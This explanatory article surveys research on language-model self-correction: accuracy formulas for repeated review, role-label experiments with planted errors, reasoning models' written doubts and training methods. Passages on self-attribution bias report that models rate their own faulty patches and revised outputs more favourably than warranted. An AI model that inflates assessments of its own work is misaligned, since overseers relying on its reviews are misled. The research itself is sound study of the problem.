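Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived what happens when a model reviews its answers again and again. Their starting point is the equation that Gao and colleagues also used for programs, with $k = 1-\beta$ as the probability that a correct answer stays correct through one round and $f = \alpha$ as the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. If $q_t$ is the share of correct answers after round $t$, then

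$$q_{t+1} = kq_t + f(1-q_t) = f + (k-f)q_t$$

Accuracy stops changing at the break-even threshold $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which in this notation is

$$q^* = \frac{f}{1-k+f}$$

Subtracting $q^*$ from both sides of the first equation gives $q_{t+1} - q^* = (k-f)(q_t - q^*)$. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to $q^*$ by $k-f$, and after $t$ rounds

$$q_t = q^* + (k-f)^t(q_0 - q^*)$$

If $|k-f| < 1$, accuracy converges to $q^*$ from any starting value, and it converges faster when $|k-f|$ is smaller. In the usual case, where $k > f$, accuracy rises with every round if it starts below $q^*$ and falls if it starts above.

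With an answer key, $k = 1$, so $q^* = 1$. Accuracy then approaches 100% for any $f$ above zero, even if the model only guesses.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives counts of how answers changed over one round of intrinsic self-correction. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to those counts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
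| Correct at first | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
| Correct answers kept, $k$ | 186 of 230 (80.9%) | 2,762 of 2,921 (94.6%) |
| Wrong answers fixed, $f$ | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Correct after one round | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Projected after two rounds | 54.7% | 87.5% |
| Projected limit, $q^*$ | 64.6% | 86.5% |

Both models fix 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one spoils correct answers more than three times as often and still gains 25.5 points, because it has few correct answers to lose. The larger one loses about a point on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts. (The 17.4% is far below what Llama-3.1-8B normally scores on GSM8K. A limit on length or an awkward answer format may have held back the first attempt, in which case part of the gain comes from a second chance to answer properly.)

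Yang and colleagues measured $k$ and $f$ in a single round and found that the formula closely predicted accuracy over five rounds, for eight models on eight benchmarks. They asked the question again each round, with only the model's latest answer in context. An agent whose context holds every previous attempt may behave differently. The formula also treats $k$ and $f$ as constants for a whole benchmark. If the model fixes its easy mistakes first, the remaining ones are harder to fix and $f$ should fall.

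Another round pays off only while $q$ is below $q^*$, a condition that can also take the form

$$\frac{f}{1-k} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Reitich points out that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 3 times the rate at which the model spoils correct answers. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times that rate, so a model that spoils more than one in 19 correct answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every error. GPT-4 may therefore have lost accuracy on GSM8K even though it was fairly cautious about changing its answers.

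### The case for intrinsic self-correction

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied most directly in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. They blamed the losses on the wording of the review prompt and on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At zero temperature, the model always picks the most likely word. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. It keeps that answer when asked to verify it, but when told to find problems with it, it responds that snakes live in forests too and switches to "tropical forest".

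At zero temperature, GPT-4 scored 84.1% on CommonSenseQA. The prompts from Huang and colleagues lowered its score to 73.6%, while neutral prompts raised it to 84.6%. Neutral prompts also raised the average score of each of the four main models across several benchmarks, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues compare the mechanism to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A review gives the model more reasoning to draw on for its final answer.

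The prompt clearly matters, but temperature cannot explain everything, since Huang and colleagues ran two of their four models at zero. They also tried a milder prompt that asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. With neutral prompts, the two teams' results for strong models are therefore about a point apart, despite their papers' opposite titles. Both effects are also small compared with the gain from voting. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Liu and colleagues' neutral review used three model calls and added 0.3 points, while a vote over three answers in the earlier experiment, with an older version of the model, added 5.8.

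The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. It lists three exceptions: reliable external feedback, large-scale fine-tuning, and tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

### How newer models do

GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are now outdated. Many newer models answer nearly all of GSM8K correctly on the first attempt, so revising their answers can fix few errors and could introduce many. Some have also learned to reason at length, and they revise their work before answering. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of correction methods, reports that these methods can raise accuracy on complex reasoning but do little for models that already reason well.

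In April 2026, Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* turned the break-even condition into a rule that a harness should ask for another round only while $f/(1-k)$ exceeds $q/(1-q)$. They tested seven models on two mathematics benchmarks and one commonsense reasoning benchmark. With self-correction, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini did not change, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. The models that avoided losses all changed fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones.

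Liu and Meng also tried a prompt that makes the model verify its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the rate at which the model changed correct answers to wrong ones from 2% to zero, and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can lower the score by at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several. The prompt kept the model from spoiling correct answers but did little to help it fix wrong ones, and Liu and Meng suspect that substantial gains require changes in training.

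The 0.5% boundary doesn't hold everywhere. In Zhang's data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B changed 4.2% of its correct GSM8K answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy still rose by 6.5 points because it started at about 80% and fixed 48% of its errors. Unlike a fixed cutoff, the inequality accounts for such cases.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. The BoolQ results partly support Liu and colleagues. Zhang tried five review prompts on 11 models, and the neutral one did the least harm. But all five lowered average accuracy, so neutral wording doesn't always improve accuracy.

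One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a classifier, or *gate*, to decide whether a first response was worth revising, using clues such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8% with no revisions, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% with the gate. Revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy on Corr2Cause from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate, accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every evaluation was independent of the training.

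The kind of task may matter more than the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included SAT, a task in which the model has to find true/false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but the model can check one without an answer key by going through the conditions in the task statement. After one review, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. For every model, at most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong.

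Gains elsewhere were smaller, and some hardly count as correction. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It changed wrong answers to right ones on 11.0% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%. It therefore abandoned more than three quarters of its originally correct answers, which is closer to guessing again than to finding mistakes. In the word game Codenames, where no single answer is correct, the same model changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

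Stav and colleagues also had two LLMs rate how easily a solver could check the answers in each part of BBEH, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Models tended to gain more from a review on the parts where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). This makes it unclear how much a review would help the sales agent. It can easily check whether the code leaves out refunds by comparing it with the owner's request, if it thinks to do so, but it can't tell from the number alone whether €51,300 is the right total.

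Models also have trouble recognising their own correct answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports a test on 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with eight attempts per problem. At least one of GPT-5.4-mini's attempts was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but when the model had to choose among its attempts, it picked a correct one on only 41.9%.

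## Why a model corrects a mistake in a message but not in its own reasoning

To fix a mistake in its reasoning, a model first has to find it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) measured the two abilities separately. Its dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four of the five tasks, with almost perfect agreement. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

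In one solution, PaLM 2 sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but the word reappears in the final answer, which is correct. Checking only the answer would miss this error.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step in each solution or answer that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 14.8% with the same prompts.

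To test repair, PaLM 2 was given the location of the faulty step from the annotations. It rewrote that step until the result differed from the original, up to eight times, and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Redoing a randomly chosen step corrected 5% to 22%, so some of the gain came from just trying again.

Four of the five models were looking for errors in another model's work, so bias towards their own work can't explain the errors they missed. These models found it hard to spot errors in reasoning regardless of which model had written it. Later experiments tested whether models find it even harder to spot errors in their own reasoning.

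### The same error in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages labeled by role: "user" for what the person wrote, "assistant" for the model's own earlier output, "tool" for the results of tool calls, and "system" for the developer's instructions. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model objects that the answer is 2 when the 3 is in the user's message, but ends its turn without comment when the 3 is in its own reply.

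Let $P_{\text{own}}$ be the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer despite an error in its own reply, and $P_{\text{user}}$ the share when the same error is in the user's message. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

On GSM8K problems with a planted reasoning error, Llama-3.1-8B recovered in 65.2% of cases when the error was in the user's message and in 1.9% when it was in its own reply, so $B$ is about 0.97. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered in 97.4% and 65.5% of cases respectively, which gives a $B$ of 0.33. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, tested on three sets of problems, the average $B$ was 0.645.

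Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the GSM8K problems, the models' average accuracy after an error of their own rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% they reached when the user made the error. "But" and "However" raised it to about 60%. (Other researchers have inserted similar expressions of doubt into failed reasoning.)

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. Two large datasets generated by reasoning models have medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Models trained to reason at length showed little or no blind spot. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.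 On GSM8K, however, its accuracy when the error was in the user's message also fell, from 65.2% to 55.6%, and that drop alone narrows the gap between correcting user errors and correcting its own.

Tsui also altered the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Tsui measured the average difference between the activations for an error in the model's reply and for the same error in a user message, then shifted Llama's activations in the direction of the user message. This raised Llama's recovery from its own GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. So the model's internal representation of the role influences correction. But "Wait" barely moves the activations in that direction, which means it works mostly in some other way.

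Tsui acknowledges a weakness in the design, which is that moving the error also moves it to a different turn. A model can naturally stop after a reply that already contains a final answer, but a user message requires a response. "Wait" may help largely because it keeps the model from stopping there.

Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. When three small models saw their own natural errors presented as if a user had made them, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have been unable to find the other errors wherever they appeared.

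### Changing the label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed the difference in turns by asking for a review in every condition. Their experiment had four steps:

1. The model solves a problem, and the harness inserts a wrong claim into its reasoning as one more thought, such as 5 × 16 = 96.
2. The model continues for two turns. The team keeps only problems on which it leaves the claim uncorrected.
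3. The harness adds an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a calculator's response, or a system message tagged "memory". In the control condition it adds nothing, so the claim appears only in the model's own thought.
4. A final message, identical in all conditions, tells the model to audit its reasoning and to identify and correct any wrong intermediate result.

Another LLM then judged whether the model had explicitly rejected the claim. The team tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model rejected the claim, for eight of the 12:

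| Model and task | Own thought only | User message | Tool response | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, generated logic puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
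| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mathematics | 66.7 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 66.7 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

In 10 of the 12 settings, at least one label produced a statistically significant rise. The largest rise in each of those ten was between 23 and 93 percentage points. In nine settings, a rise remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

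The exceptions were gpt-oss-20B and Qwen2.5-72B on multiple-choice logic, where the models already rejected most of the wrong claims without a copy. Neither gained more than 17 points. In a smaller test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim in all 57 trials, whatever the label. But Qwen3-30B in reasoning mode still went from 53.3% to 83.3% with a memory entry, so reasoning training doesn't always remove the effect.

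### Is the label really the cause?

Chen and colleagues conclude that these failures result largely from the label, not from a lack of ability. They say the model can check the claim but has not learned to treat a piece of its own reasoning as something it can single out and reject. They call this missing property *addressability*.

Their best evidence that the models could correct the mistake comes from the final answers. When the false claim appeared only in its own thought, Qwen2.5-72B rejected it on 16.7% of the mathematics problems but answered 76.7% correctly. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected it and still answered 70.0% correctly. The models reworked the problem and reached the right result without mentioning that an earlier line was wrong. Similarly, the web and desktop agents studied by Duan and colleagues sometimes recovered without recognising their errors.

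For someone who needs the right total, the experiment shows no clear benefit from relabelling. When the claim was relabelled as a memory entry, Qwen's final accuracy was 80.0% and Llama's was 56.7%. When it was relabelled as a tool response, Llama rejected it on only 3.3% of the problems but still got 86.7% of the answers right. None of the changes from the control condition was statistically significant, and with 30 problems only a large change would have been. An explicit rejection matters more when a later step, or another agent, might reuse the wrong line.

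Repetition and general warnings alone can't account for the effect. The team used Qwen's mathematics problems to test whether the copy works by showing the model where to look, putting the second copy in the model's own thought instead of a memory entry. The rejection rate was 23.3%, compared with 70.0% for the memory entry. Telling the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors gave a rate of 3.3%, and asking it to restate and verify its intermediate results gave 23.3%.

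But the role label can't explain the whole rise either, unless "label" includes its wording. Setting the copy apart with brackets, a "NOTE" prefix or a meaningless tag, without a new role, raised the rate to between 33% and 40%. When the team kept the system role but replaced the word "memory" with the nonsense word "xqzy", the rate was 30.0%, no better than with brackets. With "retrieved" it was 63.3%. For Qwen, a system role by itself seems to have added nothing to the effect of a visible boundary, and the rest of the rise depended on a word suggesting that the claim came from storage.

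The experiment also leaves out the hardest part, which is finding the error. The team had planted it and knew which claim to copy, but a harness would have to find it, and Tyen and colleagues had already shown how hard that is. The harness could instead copy every reasoning step into a memory entry. Whether that would help depends on the false-alarm rate $\varphi$, which the experiment didn't measure. Every copied claim was wrong, so a model that rejected all memory entries would have scored 100%.

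Chen and colleagues expect few false alarms. They point to a test on problems that the models normally solved, in which the models adopted a wrong claim from an outside message at most 3.3% of the time. The test shows that the models resist wrong claims, but not that they would leave correct ones alone. Qwen also lost most of this resistance when it was instructed to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, adopting the wrong claim in 70% of cases.

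That test gives the clearest sign that placement can affect the answer itself. When the wrong claim was in Qwen's own thought, the model adopted it in about 83% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the claim was also in the model's thought but 76.7% of answers were correct. The two tests used different problems and prompts, so the instruction to audit may have prompted the recalculation.

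### Do models favour their own work?

If only the label mattered, a model should be equally lenient towards any text in its own turn, whoever wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this with code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Models wrote patches for real software issues, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, either in the same turn, in a follow-up, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in a user message. Hidden tests showed which patches worked.

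To test how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones, the team measured the chance that a random working patch got a higher rating than a random faulty one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, this was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in a follow-up and to 0.89 in the same turn, mostly because GPT-5 gave its faulty patches higher ratings. But when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches placed in its own turn, the figure stayed at 0.99, so presenting a patch as the rater's own had little effect when the rater hadn't written it. Planting errors in a model's turn could therefore give a poor estimate of how it treats errors it made itself.

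Telling a model who wrote something has had mixed effects. In a related test of security ratings, Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote a patch changed the average rating by at most about half a point out of ten. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), by contrast, models tended to stick with a visible earlier answer when it was their own. When told that it came from another model, they changed their minds 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

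Other experiments ask a model to choose between its own answer and another model's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that the better models are at recognising their own texts, the more strongly they prefer them. A strong model's answer is often the better one, so preferring it isn't necessarily a bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used questions with known answers. When Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still preferred its own answer 86% of the time.

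This apparently strong favouritism may arise because a model that can't solve a problem also can't recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and having the judge compare that with the reference answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline.

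The remaining self-bias varied by model. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B did not favour its own wrong answers over those of other models. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own by 20 points, though it had made only 20 errors. So some models are biased towards their own answers, but much of what earlier work measured was ordinary difficulty in telling correct answers from wrong ones.

The bias can also grow in a correction loop. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) compared six models' scores for their own outputs with human scores during self-refinement, and found that the models overrated their outputs more as they revised them. A model running Self-Refine could therefore give its answer higher scores without improving it.

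A harness can avoid some of this by sending the finished work to a new conversation for review. Unlike relabelling a single claim, this doesn't require anyone to know where the error is. For the March total, the reviewing model would receive the owner's request and the agent's code as a user message, but it would still have to notice that the code never filters out refunds. If the harness sent only the claim that the March rows add up to €51,300, the reviewer would recalculate the sum and find nothing wrong.

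## Reasoning models that question a step before anything has failed

A *reasoning model* is an LLM trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Remarks like "Wait, is that correct?" often interrupt this reasoning, sometimes when nothing has visibly gone wrong. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how often models correct a flawed mathematical solution this way, and whether writing down the doubt helps.

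A correction is reactive or proactive depending on what comes just before it. In one reactive case, a model computes a length, gets a negative number and writes "Wait, negative length? That can't be." In a proactive case, Qwen3-14B has analysed a game correctly so far when it writes "Wait, maybe I need to think again."

### Silent divergence

Kim and colleagues use the term *silent divergence* for a chain of reasoning that moves away from the right answer while each step still looks coherent. Because no step contradicts another, nothing triggers reactive correction.

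One example is a competition problem about all rectangular boxes with surface area 54 and volume 23. It asks for the smallest sphere that can hold every one of them. The sphere has to fit the box with the longest diagonal, so the solver must maximise the diagonal. Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no reasoning training, minimises it instead. It tries a cube, finds that a cube with surface area 54 has a volume of 27 rather than 23, and drops the idea. The contradiction rules out the cube but doesn't show that minimising was the wrong goal. The model goes on to repeat the same algebraic identity for more than 200 steps.

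A version of this model fine-tuned on reasoning full of written doubts also starts by minimising. After comparing two candidate boxes, it writes that it has made "a critical mistake", rereads the question and gets the right answer. As in version B of the sales task, the model had misread the request but done the arithmetic correctly.

Kim and colleagues describe silent divergence as the main way that models without reasoning training fail. Their evidence is that GPT-5, acting as a judge, found signs of collapse in 58% of 9,644 wrong solutions. These signs included endless repetition, a switch to a different problem, and invented theorems. But these failures are not equally silent. A simple program could detect 200 repetitions of the same step, much as Reflexion's harness caught agents that repeated an action, but an invented theorem is much harder to detect.

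### How often models correct themselves

The team sampled eight solutions from each model for each of 600 problems. GPT-5 picked out the solutions in which the model took a wrong path, recognised this, and ended with the right answer, then classified what had triggered each correction. The six models without reasoning training corrected themselves in under 1% of their samples, and 108 of their 124 corrections were reactive. The table compares two of these six with four reasoning models.

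| Model | Reactive | Proactive | Proactive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 23 | 2 | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 576 | 179 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-14B (reasoning) | 484 | 138 | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (reasoning) | 475 | 256 | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B (reasoning) | 471 | 209 | 30.7% |

Proactive correction goes from nearly absent to common with reasoning training. But reactive correction also grows and accounts for most of the overall increase in correction, perhaps because longer solutions contain more contradictions to notice.

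The counts include only solutions that ended in a correct answer, so they don't show how often a model questioned a wrong step but failed to fix it, or changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### Why writing a doubt down might help

Kim and colleagues explain the benefit with an argument from information theory. An LLM writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and draws each from a distribution that depends on the text so far:

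$$a_t \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the question plus everything the model has written. According to the argument, any sign in the model's internal state that its chain is unreliable can't steer later tokens as long as it stays out of the text. Once the model writes a doubt, every later token depends on it. The model's uncertainty about the answer, measured by *entropy* $H$, should then be no higher than before, and should be lower if the doubt carries any information about whether the chain is reliable.

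The team then proves that occasional doubts are enough to bring uncertainty down. The proof assumes that whenever uncertainty is above a level $\eta$, each written doubt lowers it by at least $\delta$, whether or not an error has surfaced. It also assumes that the model writes a doubt with probability at least $\rho$ at each step. Uncertainty then falls by at least $\rho\delta$ per step on average, so if it starts at $H_0$, the expected number of steps until it reaches $\eta$ is at most

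$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

For example, if a model writes a doubt at 1% of steps and each doubt removes 0.2 bits, going from 5 bits to 1 takes at most 2,000 steps on average. The chance of a visible error doesn't appear in the formula, so the result holds even if no step ever contradicts another.

The proof assumes that every doubt is informative, which already contains most of the conclusion. It also assumes that uncertainty never rises between doubts. Low entropy means only that the model is certain. An agent fully convinced that March sales were €51,300 would have an entropy of zero even if that figure were wrong.

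Doubt that a model never writes down can still affect its answer. Reasoning models are transformers, which compute each new token using internal states from earlier positions, and those states can carry signs of an error that the text never mentions. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found behaviour that fits this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right. The models corrected the error in writing less than 6% of the time. The pattern persisted when the team hid the question, so the models weren't just solving the problem again from scratch.

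*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar result for altered chains of reasoning. Models wrote out a correction in 27% of continuations, reached the right answer without one in 45%, and carried the error through to a wrong answer in the remaining 28%.

The models' own errors were much harder to correct than planted ones, as in Tsui's experiments. When Phan and colleagues planted no errors, the models rarely recovered from reasoning that ended wrong. The paper's figures for GSM8K imply that the final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of such cases. Written doubt may therefore still matter a great deal for a model's own mistakes.

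### Inserting a doubt into a failed solution

To test whether writing out a doubt causes a model to recover from an error, Kim and colleagues collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. They cut each one off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and had the model write four continuations from that point. The baseline added no text before the continuation, while the other conditions added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right."

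About 15% of the failed solutions recovered after a doubt was inserted, although the inserted sentence never identified the mistake. Some would have recovered anyway, because an early cut can fall before the mistake, and the model then redoes that step. The baseline measures this effect. When 90% of the solution was kept, almost none recovered in the baseline, but some still recovered with an inserted doubt.

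Every solution in this experiment was wrong, so any doubt about them was justified. The experiment also had no condition with a neutral sentence, so an interruption of any kind might have helped.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) addresses both problems using four small models without reasoning training. The models had to state their confidence after each step. Theron located the first wrong step in each failed solution, replaced the stated confidence there with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. Inserting 10% rather than 95% raised the share of correct final answers by 3.7 percentage points (Mistral-7B) to 22.5 points (Phi-4). The models' original stated confidence averaged at least 95% at the step where the error occurred, so it gave almost no warning.

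A doubt makes these models reconsider a step whether or not the step is wrong. When Theron inserted the same numbers after correct steps, the 10% figure lowered the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 18.1 points.

### What a needless doubt costs

Most of the doubts that reasoning models express are needless. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 80 solutions from each of their four reasoning models and judge whether the chain was wrong when the model expressed doubt. On average, it was wrong in 24.4% of cases, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They don't report how often the chains were wrong at points where the model expressed no doubt, so it isn't clear how much better the models' doubts are than random ones.

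They argue that even a noisy signal is better than one that never comes. That depends on what happens after a false alarm. Let $\pi$ be the share of doubts that fall on wrong steps, $g$ the gain in accuracy when a step is wrong, and $h$ the loss when it is right. Theron points out that doubting pays only if $\pi g > (1-\pi)h$, or

$$\pi > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $g$ was 10.2 points and $h$ was 13.0, so at least 56% of doubts would have to be justified. Across the four models and two versions of the prompt, the threshold ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%. Only one of the eight values was below 24.4%, and it was calculated from a loss that wasn't statistically significant. Models like these would usually lose accuracy if they doubted as indiscriminately as reasoning models do.

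Questioning a step before anything has failed probably does reasoning models little harm, because a recheck seldom changes their answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, analysed what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these reflections kept the existing answer, right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

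The main drawback is therefore longer output. Between 17% and 48% of the models' tokens came after the first answer, and these tokens raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. In one solution examined in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a "Wait" reopened a confirmed step and led to about 700 tokens of fruitless work.

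### Does "Wait" predict a better answer?

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about self-interruption. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o look for solutions in which the model changed strategy midway, typically after a phrase like "Wait, let's re-evaluate". Across more than a million solutions to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles, only 6.3% contained such a shift, and those solutions were usually less accurate.

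For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without. Much of that gap comes from pooling the three tasks, because more than 80% of the shifts were on the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the difference shrank to about 8 points.

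The finding shows that the word "Wait" is weak evidence that a model has corrected itself. It doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model is more likely to reconsider an attempt that is already going badly, just as people who see a doctor are on average sicker than people who don't.

The two researchers also triggered reconsideration themselves, which gets around this problem. They asked the model each question again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model fixed 50,574 wrong answers (23.3% of its errors) and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones (22.8% of its correct answers). By the formula for repeated rounds, the break-even accuracy is about 51%, and the cue helped because the model started well below that.

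Both teams found that an added doubt can help, and they disagree mainly about the doubts that models produce unprompted. Part of the difference is in what they counted, since Kim and colleagues included only solutions that ended correctly, mostly from larger models with much more reasoning training. For DeepSeek-R1, the one full reasoning model in the other study, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report that shifts occurred at a rate of at most 0.25% in one analysis and about 5% in another, so their study provides little evidence about such models.

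*Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the model has settled on an answer, and usually extends or redirects its reasoning, from one that comes afterwards to double-check. Kang and colleagues measured only what follows a first answer, so if an earlier doubt led the model to correct an error and reach the right answer, their data would count that as a correct first try.

### Training the habit

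Kim and colleagues found that a small amount of training can stop models from expressing uncertainty. They told models to solve problems without expressing it, kept 800 correct solutions from each model, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3% and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 16.7% to 3.3%. The team attributes the drop to the loss of expressed uncertainty, although these solutions may also contain less reasoning of other kinds.

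Banning nine words such as "wait" and "maybe" lowered scores less, by about 10%. The models sometimes wrote "hold on" in place of the banned words.

Training in the other direction used LIMO, a collection of 800 solutions by reasoning models in which "Wait" appears an average of 77 times each. This training raised the AIME24 scores of three Qwen models by up to 2.6 times, but other models of similar size got worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that it worked only for models that already gave words like "Wait" a reasonable probability.

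A model can learn to question its answers without getting much better at correcting them. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off at either the first or the sixth statement of the answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the longer solutions, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

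Researchers had tried to train self-correction directly before reasoning models were common. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems, told it that there might be an error, and had it answer again. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first answer to 41.4% on the second. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections barely helped. The examples corrected mistakes made by an earlier version of the model, and the skill didn't carry over to the mistakes it made after training. The model also learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged.

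Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same habit, because a right answer on the first attempt earns as much as a right answer after a correction. The team's method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward for its second answer and pays a penalty if its first answers drift from those of the original model. In the second, both answers earn reward, and the second also gets a bonus:

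$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

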